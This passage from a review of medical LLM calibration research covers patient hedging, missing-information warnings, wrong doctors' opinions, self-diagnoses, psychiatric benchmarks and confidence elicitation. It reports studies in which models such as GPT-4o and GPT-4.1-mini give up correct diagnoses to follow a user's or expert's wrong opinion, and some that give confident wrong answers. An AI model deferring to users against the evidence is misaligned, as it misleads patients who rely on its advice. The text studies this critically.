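| Physicians | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.6 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −9.4 | −2.6 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −7.8 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | +4.3 | −21.8 | −22.8 | −13.4 | −14.2 |
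| Qwen2.5-32B | −8.3 | −19.9 | −20.3 | −16.2 | −13.0 |

MedGemma-27B was the steadiest model, but it was also the least accurate on the original messages. The other four all became less accurate on average when the patient sounded unsure.

The filter makes the physicians' figures look better than they should, because it removes every case in which their majority answer changed. Of the 223 hedged messages that physicians answered, the majority answer changed on 51 for home management, 21 for visits and 30 for tests and referrals. Different physicians read the two versions, so some of those changes were probably ordinary disagreement. The filter is a reasonable way to find cases where a model's answer should stay the same, but it can't show that physicians are steadier than models.

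The unfiltered results also need careful reading because, as the researchers warn, the overall tone figures compare rewrites from two sources with a baseline pooled from all four. Physicians' accuracy on tests and referrals was 86.6% when the patient hedged, compared with 92.1% for the pooled baseline. It was about 89.6% on the original messages from the same two sources, so nearly half of the apparent fall comes from the choice of cases.

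Comparing messages within one source avoids both problems. On the Reddit posts, without the filter, physicians' accuracy on the visit question was 90.9% for the original messages and 89.7% for the hedged ones, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 81.2%. The filter alone therefore does not explain the difference between physicians and GPT-4o.

It is less clear that the hedges caused the fall. On the same posts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 82.4% when the rewrite only removed the patient's gender, almost as low as with hedges. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 81.0% to 58.2% with hedges, but to 51.8% when the patient's gender changed. For the gender edits, GPT-4o was instructed to leave the rest of the message unchanged. These models may react to almost any edit, and if so, much of the loss is unrelated to how certain the patient sounds. A paraphrase that keeps both tone and gender would be a useful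 control.

The direction of the change also varies by case. The patient with diarrhea and constipation guessed that a "somewhat spicy" lunch was to blame, and the rewrite made the lunch "possibly spicy". Physicians saw no need for tests in either version. None of the five models recommended tests for the original message, but all five did for the rewrite. A cancer patient had a week of painful, difficult swallowing, which the rewrite changed to "some difficulty swallowing", and it asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. Physicians wanted a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models stopped recommending either after the rewrite.

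Both examples change the meaning as well as the tone. In the first, the hedge weakens a harmless explanation for the pain, which could be a reason to investigate. In the second, "some" makes the symptom sound milder. The physicians' steady answers suggest that these differences were too small to change the right decision, but the differences could still justify a small change in confidence.

The study did not measure confidence, and a triage decision is a poor substitute for it because a small shift in confidence can change the decision when a much larger one would not. With the 2% threshold for a visit from the earlier example, a model would change its advice if its estimate of the risk fell from 3% to 1%, but not if it fell from 90% to 10%.

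### An earlier test with looser rewriting

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried the method a year earlier in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, with less control over the rewriting. They used a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite 100 messages in an uncertain tone, half from OncQA and half from r/AskDocs. Their instructions listed hedges to use, such as "sort of", "maybe" and "suppose", but didn't limit how many.

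Rewriting lengthened the average Reddit post from 164 words to 264. In a 30-word example from OncQA, a patient writes that she feels "really lightheaded" and almost passed out when she got up, but her husband caught her. In the 94-word rewrite, she feels "sort of" lightheaded and thinks she "might have almost passed out". She also suggests low blood pressure as the cause and asks whether to drink some water. A model would have good reason to answer the rewrite differently, because it weakens the symptom, adds a possible cause and changes the question.

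The raters were 36 medical students. The four models were GPT-4, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med-70B, a model built for medicine. To compare how steady their decisions were, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the rewrite:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the yes-or-no answers to the original message and the rewrite, respectively. The mutual information between them was higher for the students than for the models on nearly all questions and rewrites, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students' decisions were steadier.

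But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, so it can make a model that never changes its answers look less steady than a student who sometimes does. Suppose a model recommends tests for 98% of patients and never changes its answer after a rewrite. Its mutual information is only about 0.10, using natural logarithms. A student who recommends tests for half of the patients, and changes the answer in 20% of cases, scores about 0.19.

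The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their low mutual information could come largely from that lack of variety. *Sense and Sensitivity* reports the change in accuracy on matched cases, which does not have this flaw. The later study also improved on MedPerturb by limiting the hedges and replacing the students with qualified physicians.

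### Warnings that the information may be incomplete

Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured confidence, but they put the uncertainty in a warning to the model and left the case unchanged. Their August 2026 study tested five models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on 500 MedMCQA exam questions. Each model had to choose an option and rate its confidence numerically.

Every question appeared in four conditions, with the same wording, options and correct answer. C0 had no warning. C1 included a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. C2 included a warning that information might be ambiguous or partly missing, with a request to consider this before answering. C3 included a statement that the information might be insufficient for "a fully certain diagnosis", with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain.

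| Model | Accuracy, C0 to C3 | Average confidence, C0 to C3 | Share of wrong answers with high confidence, C0 to C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% to 83.6% | 80.9% to 79.8% | 20% to 17% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% to 80.4% | 90.9% to 89.5% | 83% to 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% to 68.2% | 90.1% to 86.0% | 84% to 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% to 75.0% | 90.8% to 89.5% | 89% to 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% to 49.6% | 98.7% to 97.1% | 99% to 98% |

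The last column is the study's confident-error rate divided by its error rate, with high confidence starting at 80%.

Average confidence fell by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure "to internalize uncertainty signals". But they define a model as calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right a share $p$ of the time. The warnings removed no facts and accuracy hardly changed, so by that definition a calibrated model's confidence should hardly have changed either.

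GPT-5 came close to meeting that standard. Its average confidence was 1.9 points below its accuracy at C0 and 3.8 points below at C3. If it had responded to the strongest warning as the researchers wanted, lowering its average confidence by 20 points to about 61%, its calibration would have been far worse. With accuracy still at 83.6%, it would have been underconfident by almost 23 points. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it would have risen from 0.040 to at least 0.227.

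The other four models were already overconfident about the exam questions at C0, the condition without a warning, so the warnings did not cause their overconfidence. In that condition, confidence exceeded accuracy by 12.5 points for GPT-4o, 15.8 for Llama-3-8B, 19.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 48.9 for Mistral-7B. Lower confidence would have improved these models' calibration in all four conditions.

The warnings also had more effect than the averages suggest. GPT-4o-mini gave high confidence to 84% of its wrong answers without a warning and 51% with the strongest one. GPT-4o's share fell from 83% to 66%. Many wrong answers may have needed only a small drop in confidence to fall below the 80% threshold for high confidence. Right answers may have fallen below it too, so these figures don't show that either model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

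One good argument supports the researchers' reading. In practice, people add a warning like C3 mostly when something is missing, so the warning itself is evidence. If a nurse forwards a patient's message with the note "I couldn't get the full history", a model should lower its confidence even if the message looks complete. But these exam questions still contained every fact, so a model that could see this was right to give the warning little weight. A test of whether models use such warnings well needs some cases where the warning is true and the missing information lowers accuracy.

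### Someone else has ruled out the diagnosis

A message can also express certainty about the diagnosis itself. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) added another doctor's opinion, always against the correct answer, to exam questions. They used the 1,273 MedQA test questions and a harder set from Medbullets, a website for medical students.

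The researchers varied three things, which gave eight versions of each question. The opinion came from either novices or experts, and it was either definitive (other physicians "ruled out" the answer) or hedged (they thought it "might not be" the answer). The prompt described the model as either a medical assistant or a medical expert.

Wrong opinions influenced all eight models, to different degrees. Tone had the largest effect, with definitive opinions causing more errors than hedged ones. Opinions from experts caused more errors than those from novices, and the model's assigned role mattered least. GPT-4o was the most easily influenced, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller open models started out less accurate but changed less, and a wrong opinion sometimes improved their accuracy.

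Two details of the prompts make the results harder to interpret. Each prompt told the model to "choose the correct answer accordingly" after giving the opinion, so a model that followed a wrong opinion was partly doing what the user asked. The supplement also swaps the main text's labels for the two tones, calling "ruled out" hedged and "might not be" definitive. This is probably a slip, because the main text explains its labels with examples. But if the researchers also used the supplement's labels to analyse the data, the hedged wording was the more harmful one.

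Even without these problems, a drop in accuracy would not prove that the models deferred too much. Another doctor's opinion can be real evidence, especially if that doctor examined the patient. Suppose a model gives appendicitis an 80% probability and then learns that an expert has ruled it out. If such experts are right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has appendicitis, the probability should fall to

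$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%.$$

If the opinion comes from a novice who is right only 60% of the time, the probability of appendicitis should be about 73%. A calibrated model would therefore abandon the diagnosis if the expert disagreed with it, but keep it if the novice did.

It was reasonable for the models to give experts more weight than novices, and definitive opinions more weight than tentative ones. But a test in which the opinion is always wrong can't show whether they gave the right amount of weight, because any deference lowers accuracy. A better test would include correct opinions at a rate that matches how reliable the source is supposed to be.

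Lim and colleagues advise people to hedge when they pass on an opinion that might be wrong. This is sensible if the hedge is honest, but a patient who hedges a specialist's firm and correct diagnosis makes good evidence look weak.

### Patients who name their own diagnosis

A patient's guess deserves less weight than a doctor's opinion, because it mostly repeats what the listed symptoms already show. Li and colleagues tested such guesses with GPT-4.1-mini on 949 diagnostic questions from MedQA. Without answer options to choose from, the model had to name the diagnosis, and it was correct 59.9% of the time.

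They then changed the prompts in four ways. In one version, the user stated a belief that contradicted the model's original answer. In another, the user asked, "Is answer X correct?", where X also differed from the original answer. A third version added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, and a fourth retold the case in the first person. The table splits the changed results into losses and gains, calculated from the share of results that changed and the accuracy afterwards.

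| Change to the prompt | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, anxious tone | 7% | 6% | 58.7% |
| First person | 8% | 7% | 59.6% |
| User states a contrary belief | 21% | 10% | 49.2% |
| User asks, "Is answer X correct?" | 3% | 19% | 76.4% |

The percentages are shares of all 949 questions. Urgency and first-person wording changed the result on about one question in seven, but losses and gains nearly cancelled out. At least some of these changes are probably due to chance, because GPT-4.1-mini ran at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the original prompt would show how many results change with identical wording.

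The user's stated belief had a much larger effect than the urgent sentence. After the stated belief was added, GPT-4.1-mini gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions it had originally got right, compared with about an eighth after the urgent sentence. A patient's guess should change far fewer answers when the symptoms stay the same. On MedXpertQA, a harder question set, the stated belief changed the result on 24.7% of questions and the urgent sentence on 13.4%.

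When the user asked "Is answer X correct?", 22.3% of the MedQA results changed, mostly from wrong to right. Judging one proposed diagnosis is a different task from finding one without any options, and often an easier one, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the question improved the model's reasoning. The results do suggest that GPT-4.1-mini seldom gave up a correct diagnosis just because a user asked about another.

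These experiments recorded only whether answers were right or wrong, so they can't show how far the model's confidence moved. A direct test would keep the symptoms fixed and vary only how certain the patient sounds, from "maybe it's a kidney stone" to "it's definitely a kidney stone". The patient would be right in some cases and wrong in others, and the model would give a probability for each possible diagnosis. A calibrated model would give nearly the same probabilities in both versions. The probabilities would also show whether a model keeps the correct diagnosis but lowers its confidence, for example from 80% to 50%, because the patient disagrees.

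### Taking the tone out of real messages

Li and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the tone from real patients' messages. They collected 2,697 diagnostic questions from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation service, and rewrote each one as a short, neutral, third-person case description. The rewriting removed emotional language, irrelevant details and the patient's own guesses, and turned requests that mixed several questions into a single diagnostic question. Five models answered both versions: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

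With the neutral text, the models gave shorter differentials, and a larger share of the listed conditions was plausible. But the lists left out more of the highly likely and dangerous conditions. The researchers had three stronger models decide which conditions belonged in each group, so the results partly measure agreement with those models. The researchers don't regard either version as better overall.

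Removing only the guesses and irrelevant details had little effect. Removing the emotional tone and first-person wording, or tidying up the request, made a larger difference. This seems to conflict with the experiment on stated beliefs, but in that experiment the belief always contradicted the model's answer. A real patient may guess correctly or just ask whether a condition is possible, and many patients don't guess at all.

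The neutral versions also led the models to produce far fewer statements that the information was insufficient or unclear, and more claims about the patient that the text did not support. Li and colleagues describe this behaviour as "more cautious", but both changes look like less caution.

If the rewriting preserved all the evidence, the models should have expressed the same amount of doubt both times. One possible explanation for the difference is that a tidy case description resembles an exam question, which usually contains enough information for an answer. Another is that the rewriting removed real doubt along with the emotion. For example, if a patient writes "I think it started on Monday, but I'm not sure", a neutral summary may state the date as a fact.

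## Changing how much evidence the case contains

The other way to vary certainty is to change the findings and keep the patient's tone the same. For the man with stomach pain, a test writer could add a scan that shows an inflamed appendix, delete the sentence about the pain moving, or add blood in his urine, which points towards a kidney stone. A calibrated model would become more confident in appendicitis after the scan and less confident after the deletion or the blood, so a model that never adjusts its confidence would fail this test.

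### Building cases from diagnostic criteria

Psychiatry suits this method because its diagnoses follow written rules about which symptoms a patient must have and for how long. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) presents a benchmark of 24,750 generated cases based on DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The researchers turned the criteria for 23 disorders into a graph, which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist reviewed. The graph links each disorder to its symptoms and records how many a diagnosis requires and how long they must last. Another 87 entries describe how to tell a disorder from one that resembles it.

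One of these entries covers major depressive disorder and bipolar II disorder. Both involve episodes of depression, but people with bipolar II have also had hypomania, a spell of unusually high mood and energy that is milder than mania. The entry applies when a depressed patient reports some hypomanic symptoms. The diagnosis is bipolar II if those symptoms have ever met the full criteria for a hypomanic episode, and major depressive disorder otherwise.

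To build a case, the researchers start with a list of findings from the graph. For this pair, the list contains enough symptoms for a depressive episode (at least five, lasting two weeks) and a few hypomanic ones. They choose a specific form for each symptom, so "loss of interest" might become withdrawal from friends, and add an age, gender, job and marital status. To keep any single model's style from dominating, GPT, Gemini and Qwen models each turn these details into a short account that doesn't name the diagnosis. Finally, the researchers add four answer options, taking the wrong ones from disorders with overlapping symptoms.

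The table follows an invented patient, a 26-year-old nurse, through the benchmark's four types of case.

| Type | Number of cases | What the model reads about the nurse | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chart | 1,725 | A clinical summary with every symptom and duration that bipolar II requires | Bipolar II |
| Incomplete self-report | 3,450 | Her own account of the low and high spells, with some required symptoms left out | Bipolar II |
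| Ambiguous | 6,525 | Her account of a full depressive episode and some "buzzing" days, without saying how many or what else changed | Both major depression and bipolar II |
| Resolved | 13,050 | The same account, plus six days in spring when she felt on top of the world, slept three hours a night, talked non-stop and started four projects, which worried her sister | Bipolar II |

The six days determine the answer because DSM-5 requires a hypomanic episode to last at least four days in a row and to be noticeable to other people. If she had written that the buzzing never lasted more than an afternoon, the answer would be major depression.

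For charts and self-reports, the model must pick one option. For the other two types, it may pick one or more and gets credit only if its selection matches the correct answer exactly. The researchers tested 22 models, and the table shows seven of them. Their developers have since released newer ones.

| Accuracy | Full chart | Incomplete self-report | Ambiguous | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0% | 88.5% | 9.0% | 77.7% |
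| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85.3% | 84.2% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 2.5% |

Replacing a full chart with an incomplete self-report lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and by 3.7 points for larger ones. But the self-reports are also in everyday language, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing evidence. GPT-5-mini scored 17 points higher on the self-reports, so the amount of evidence can't be the only influence on these scores. Accuracy is also a poor measure of calibration here. If the nurse leaves out two required symptoms, bipolar II may still be the best guess, but a model should be less sure of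 it.

### Committing to one diagnosis or keeping two

The ambiguous and resolved cases are a better test of changing evidence because both are first-person accounts and differ mainly in whether they contain the deciding finding. Across the seven models in the table, better performance on one type went with worse performance on the other. Open-weight models scored an average of 23 points higher on ambiguous cases than on resolved ones, whereas proprietary models scored 40 points lower. The researchers call this a trade-off in diagnostic commitment. The open-weight models often kept a diagnosis that the evidence had ruled out, while the proprietary models often dropped one that was still possible.

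A model could show this pattern even if its probabilities were sensible. Suppose it gives the nurse a 60% chance of major depression and a 40% chance of bipolar II in the ambiguous version, and 15% and 85% in the resolved one. If it lists every diagnosis above 10%, it names both disorders in both versions and gets only the ambiguous one right. If it lists only diagnoses above 50%, it names one disorder in each version and gets only the resolved one right. With a cut-off of 30%, it would get both right. The probabilities are the same under all three cut-offs, so a low score may reflect the model's rule for listing diagnoses rather than its confidence in them.

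Even so, a model whose probabilities followed the evidence should name several diagnoses more often in ambiguous cases than in resolved ones. GPT-5.1 apparently did not. In resolved cases, its answers included the right diagnosis about 94% of the time but were exactly right only 70% of the time, so it added a wrong diagnosis in roughly a quarter of them. In ambiguous cases, it named the correct pair 22.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a wrong diagnosis in roughly 18% of resolved cases and named the correct pair in roughly 15% of ambiguous ones. Both models may have named other combinations of diagnoses in ambiguous cases, but probably not often, since about 95% of the diagnoses they named there were correct.

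Both models used the deciding finding. A model that ignored it and always named one of the two disorders would get about half of the resolved cases right, and these two got at least 70%. The finding seems to have helped them choose which diagnosis to name, with little effect on how many they named.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. The prompt asks whether one or several diagnoses "are correct", not which ones remain possible. A patient can't have both major depressive disorder and bipolar II, because a history of hypomania rules out the former. A model that interpreted the question literally would therefore name one disorder even if it assigned them equal probability. This could explain low scores on ambiguous cases, but not why the same models added a second diagnosis to resolved cases.

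The researchers also varied the instructions for the resolved cases. All the models did well when told to choose only one answer, but much worse when told to choose "one or more" or all that applied. So the models could usually identify the best diagnosis but had difficulty deciding whether the others were still plausible. They don't have to decide this when told to choose one answer, but a real patient's message contains no such instruction.

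The overall score favours models that commit to one diagnosis, because the benchmark has twice as many resolved cases as ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest overall score, at 62.7%. If only the ambiguous and resolved cases counted, with equal weight, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 would lead with about 47% each. With this weighting, a model that always found the right pair of disorders and named both would score 50%, higher than any of the 22 models.

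None of these scores measures calibration directly, even if the labels are right. When GPT-5.1 answers an ambiguous case with "bipolar II", it might give that diagnosis a probability of 51% or 95%. The test would reveal more if the model gave a probability for each option. It should then give the two disorders similar probabilities in an ambiguous case and give one a clearly higher probability in a resolved case.

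### Confidence as the evidence grows

Ahmad Nazzal did record confidence, in a much smaller 2026 study of the choice between depression and Alzheimer's disease. The two are easy to confuse in older people because depression can impair memory and thinking. Nazzal wrote 45 synthetic vignettes that varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one explanation, whether findings conflicted, and whether information was missing. He gave each one to gpt-4.1-nano with three different prompts, for a total of 135 trials.

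The model's confidence mostly moved in the right direction. It rose as the evidence moved further from the point where the two diagnoses were equally likely, and fell when information was missing. It was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even after adjusting for the strength of the evidence. When the model had to choose between the two diagnoses, its accuracy was 93.5%, its average confidence was 78.4% and its AUROC was 0.876.

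These averages suggest underconfidence of about 15 points, but the model was overconfident in vignettes where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease although some findings pointed to depression. Its errors clustered in these cases, where it leaned towards depression. A doctor who relied on the averages might wrongly assume that the model's confidence was always too low.

The evidence for this cluster is limited. With an accuracy of 93.5%, the model made at most nine errors, and because each vignette appeared three times, these errors could come from as few as three vignettes. The AUROC depends on the same few errors. The study shows that a small model can respond to changes in evidence, but a larger set of conflicting cases is needed to establish where it fails.

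*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* also tested gpt-4.1-nano on exam questions from MetaMedQA, where its accuracy was 56.4%, its average confidence 79.7% and its AUROC 0.582. Its average confidence was nearly the same as on the vignettes, but its accuracy was 37 points lower, so it went from 15 points underconfident to 23 points overconfident. Nazzal's vignettes varied the evidence for a single choice, so they could not have shown that the model failed to adjust its confidence to a harder set of questions.

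In a consultation, a doctor usually gets evidence in pieces. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested confidence at six points in a case, when the model had seen 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the information. The 1% level was a single exchange or sentence. The 583 cases came from a synthetic patient dataset, a collection of doctor–patient dialogues and MedQA, and the model had to name the diagnosis without a list of options.

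They illustrate the problem with a patient who has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. A badly calibrated model diagnoses appendicitis with 98% confidence. When the patient mentions watery diarrhea, it switches to a urinary tract infection with 95% confidence. A better model asks about diarrhea before naming a diagnosis, and its confidence is 60% after the answer. It then asks whether anyone else is ill. When told that the patient's wife and daughter fell sick after a shared restaurant meal, it diagnoses gastroenteritis with 90% confidence.

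Ren and colleagues compared 27 existing ways of estimating confidence and found that their performance varied considerably between the three datasets. They then developed their own method, MedConf, which estimates confidence from how well the available information supports the diagnosis:

1. The model makes a preliminary diagnosis from the information so far.
2. It retrieves medical reference material on that disease and summarises the expected symptoms and how important each one is.
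3. It compares this list with the patient's account and marks each symptom as supporting the diagnosis, contradicting it or missing.
4. A weighted combination of these marks becomes the confidence score.

For the man with stomach pain, MedConf might count the movement of the pain and the loss of appetite as support for appendicitis, and count information about fever as missing because the case doesn't mention it. The score therefore comes with reasons, and the missing items suggest what to ask next.

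On the synthetic patients, with Llama-3.1 as the model, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 existing methods, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy improved by 0.410. Ren and colleagues also report that MedConf had the best results on all three datasets with both models they tested, so its advantage doesn't depend on weak methods lowering the average.

But neither measure shows whether the scores are calibrated. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90% as the case unfolds while confidence rises from 10% to 30%, the correlation can be perfect although the model is badly underconfident at the end. The number of sentences in the case would probably correlate with accuracy too, since models tend to do better with more information, so it would be a useful baseline for MedConf.

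Having enough information is also different from having a probable diagnosis. Ren and colleagues point out that the same symptoms can fit several diseases, so a diagnosis that matches everything the patient says may still be wrong. MedConf's marks address this only partly, because they compare the patient with one disease at a time. In the ambiguous version of the nurse's case, she has all the symptoms required for major depression, so that diagnosis could score high. Its probability should still be near 50%, because bipolar II is just as plausible. To account for this, the method would also have to score bipolar II and ensure that the probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

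### Deleting facts from exam questions

Existing exam questions are an easier source of incomplete cases. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini find and delete the details needed to answer questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a company that makes study material for doctors. They made four versions of each question by keeping or deleting these details and by including or leaving out an option to abstain.

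They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which lists the answer options a model cannot rule out, so a longer list means more uncertainty. They used 30% of the questions to find a probability cut-off that keeps the correct answer on the list at least 90% of the time, and applied that cut-off to the rest. Suppose the cut-off is 15%. If a model gives appendicitis 60%, a stomach infection 20% and a kidney stone 10%, the first two stay on the list. If deleting the detail that the pain moved from the case description changes these figures to 40%, 30% and 20%, all three stay.

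Machcha and colleagues found that, for most models, adding an option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than deleting facts did. Combining the two changes produced the largest increases. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions, because its uncertainty did not always rise when it could abstain. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step brought little improvement.

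Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes models safer. The option lets a model avoid a wrong answer, but part of its effect on uncertainty may be mechanical, because a list can grow longer when there is one more option to include. Abstaining is also the wrong response to a question that still contains all its facts. It would be fairer to compare complete and incomplete questions that both offer the option. A well-calibrated model would abstain much more often on the incomplete ones.

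The weak effect of deleting facts has two possible explanations. The models may not have detected that something important was missing, or the remaining facts and the answer options may still have been enough to identify the right answer, in which case high confidence was justified. The size of the fall in accuracy distinguishes the two, as it does for the warnings that information might be incomplete. If deleting the facts lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, average confidence should also fall by about 30 points. If accuracy stays near 80%, the questions still contained enough information to answer them.

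### Deleting the correct option

Several of the experiments described earlier left the facts in place and deleted the correct option. Deleting facts from the case calls for a different answer. In this table, the man with stomach pain has appendicitis.

| | Appendicitis is an option | Appendicitis is not an option |
|---|---|---|
| His message includes the scan | Appendicitis, with high confidence | "None of the above", with high confidence |
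| His message lacks the deciding facts | Moderate confidence in appendicitis, or "insufficient information" | Low confidence in every listed diagnosis, or "insufficient information" |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues used complete questions (the upper right cell), but their replacement option read "insufficient information". As noted earlier, deleting an option removes no evidence about the patient, so the low abstention rates, 38% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5, don't prove that the models overlooked missing evidence.

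The objection does not excuse a confident wrong diagnosis. If the scan shows appendicitis, answering "kidney stone" with 90% confidence is badly wrong whatever the other options are called. A calibrated model that picked a listed diagnosis only because the task seemed to require one would state very low confidence in it. Confidence was above 80% for 69% of GPT-4o's wrong choices, nearly all of Mistral-7B's, and 23% of GPT-5's. The published figures for Llama-3 can't be right, because they put confident wrong answers at 82.8% of the total and all wrong answers at 79.8%.

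GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%. This was the right direction, but the drop was far too small if "insufficient information" counts as the correct answer. By that standard, GPT-5 was overconfident by 50 points, slightly more than GPT-4o, which was overconfident by 48.

"None of the above" avoids the objection because it is true when the list lacks the right answer. Guo and colleagues used this label in one version of their test. The table compares how often models chose the correct answer when it was listed with how often they chose "None of the above" when it was not. In both conditions, the list also had three wrong options.

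| | Correct answer chosen when listed | "None of the above" chosen when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 84.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2, US licensing exams (MedQA) | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2, difficult published cases (JAMA) | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o, difficult published cases (JAMA) | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| Average of 17 models, difficult published cases (JAMA) | 52.5% | 26.0% |

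GPT-5.2 chose the correct option in 78.5% of the JAMA cases when it was listed, but chose "None of the above" in only 50.7% when it was missing. So in at least 27.8% of the cases, it found the correct answer when it was listed and picked a wrong one when it was not. The model can't be expected to notice that an answer is missing if it doesn't know the answer. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these errors, though choosing the best of four options is easier than being sure that three of them are wrong.

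The question in the JAMA cases is "What would you do next?", and a patient may have more than one reasonable next step. If the researchers delete the best step, the second best may still be defensible, and choosing it is a less serious error than naming the wrong disease. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears on MedQA, where GPT-5.2's rates were 92.2% and 74.0%.

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of wrong options. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" 83.8% of the time with one wrong option, 63.0% with two and 50.7% with three. They interpret this as a growing aversion to abstaining as options are added. A simpler explanation, which requires no change in the model's willingness to abstain, fits the figures almost as well. Suppose that about half of the cases have one wrong option that GPT-5.2 always chooses if it is listed. Because the researchers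 drew the wrong options at random from three, that option would be present a third of the time with one wrong option, two thirds of the time with two, and always with three. The error rates would then be about 16%, 33% and 49%, compared with actual rates of 16.2%, 37.0% and 49.3%.

GPT-5.2's rate on the JAMA cases fell to 25% when the option read "I don't know" and to 20% when it read "I need assistance". The false-label objection applies to both wordings. A further experiment addresses it by offering "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. Guo and colleagues told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could rule out every listed answer, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to decide.

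GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on each of the three datasets, but it picked a wrong option in about half of the JAMA cases. The false-label objection can't explain these errors, because an accurate label was available whether or not GPT-5.2 knew the answer. Guo and colleagues recorded only its choices, so the experiment doesn't show how confident it was, and a wrong choice made with 35% confidence would be much less worrying than one made with 95%.

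MetaMedQA scores missing answers and unanswerable questions separately. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) used it in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* to show that models often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. In the later reanalysis, gpt-4.1-nano recognised only 19.1% of the missing answers and 25.9% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.5 scored 49 points higher on missing answers but only 30 points higher on unanswerable questions. Tests that only delete the correct option would therefore have overstated the improvement in recognising when a question can't be answered.

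## Getting a confidence number from the model

A calibration test needs a confidence value for every answer, but most replies don't contain one. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, look up the probability it assigned to the answer it wrote, or repeat the question and count how often the same answer comes back. They can also ask for a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each.

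To compare these methods, suppose the man with stomach pain writes, "My stomach has hurt since yesterday. The pain began around my navel and has moved to the lower right, and I have no appetite. What is it?" As before, 60 in 100 people who send this message have appendicitis. The replies to him in this section are invented.

### Asking for a percentage

In the one-step version, the prompt asks for a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In the two-step version, the researcher sends the model the question and its own answer, then asks how certain that answer is. Dividing the number by 100 gives the confidence $p$. The model's reply to the man is "Appendicitis. Confidence: 90%," so $p = 0.90$.

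Asking the model to state its confidence takes a few extra words or a second request, and it works with any model that produces text. But the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its reply, so the number isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. For each question, the model had to divide 100% among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The largest gaps were 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B and 5.4 for GPT-4o, although the abstract lists GPT-4o's as the largest.

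GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points among both right and wrong answers, so a gap of five points between the two averages does little to separate them. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be only about 0.60. The same gap could be useful if confidence hardly varied within each set.

Omar and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 75.5%. The two most accurate models were underconfident on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 74.0% accuracy and 69.7% confidence, and GPT-4o had 73.8% and 63.0%.

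*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with the two-step method. The study drew 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties, computed accuracy and ECE for each specialty, and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
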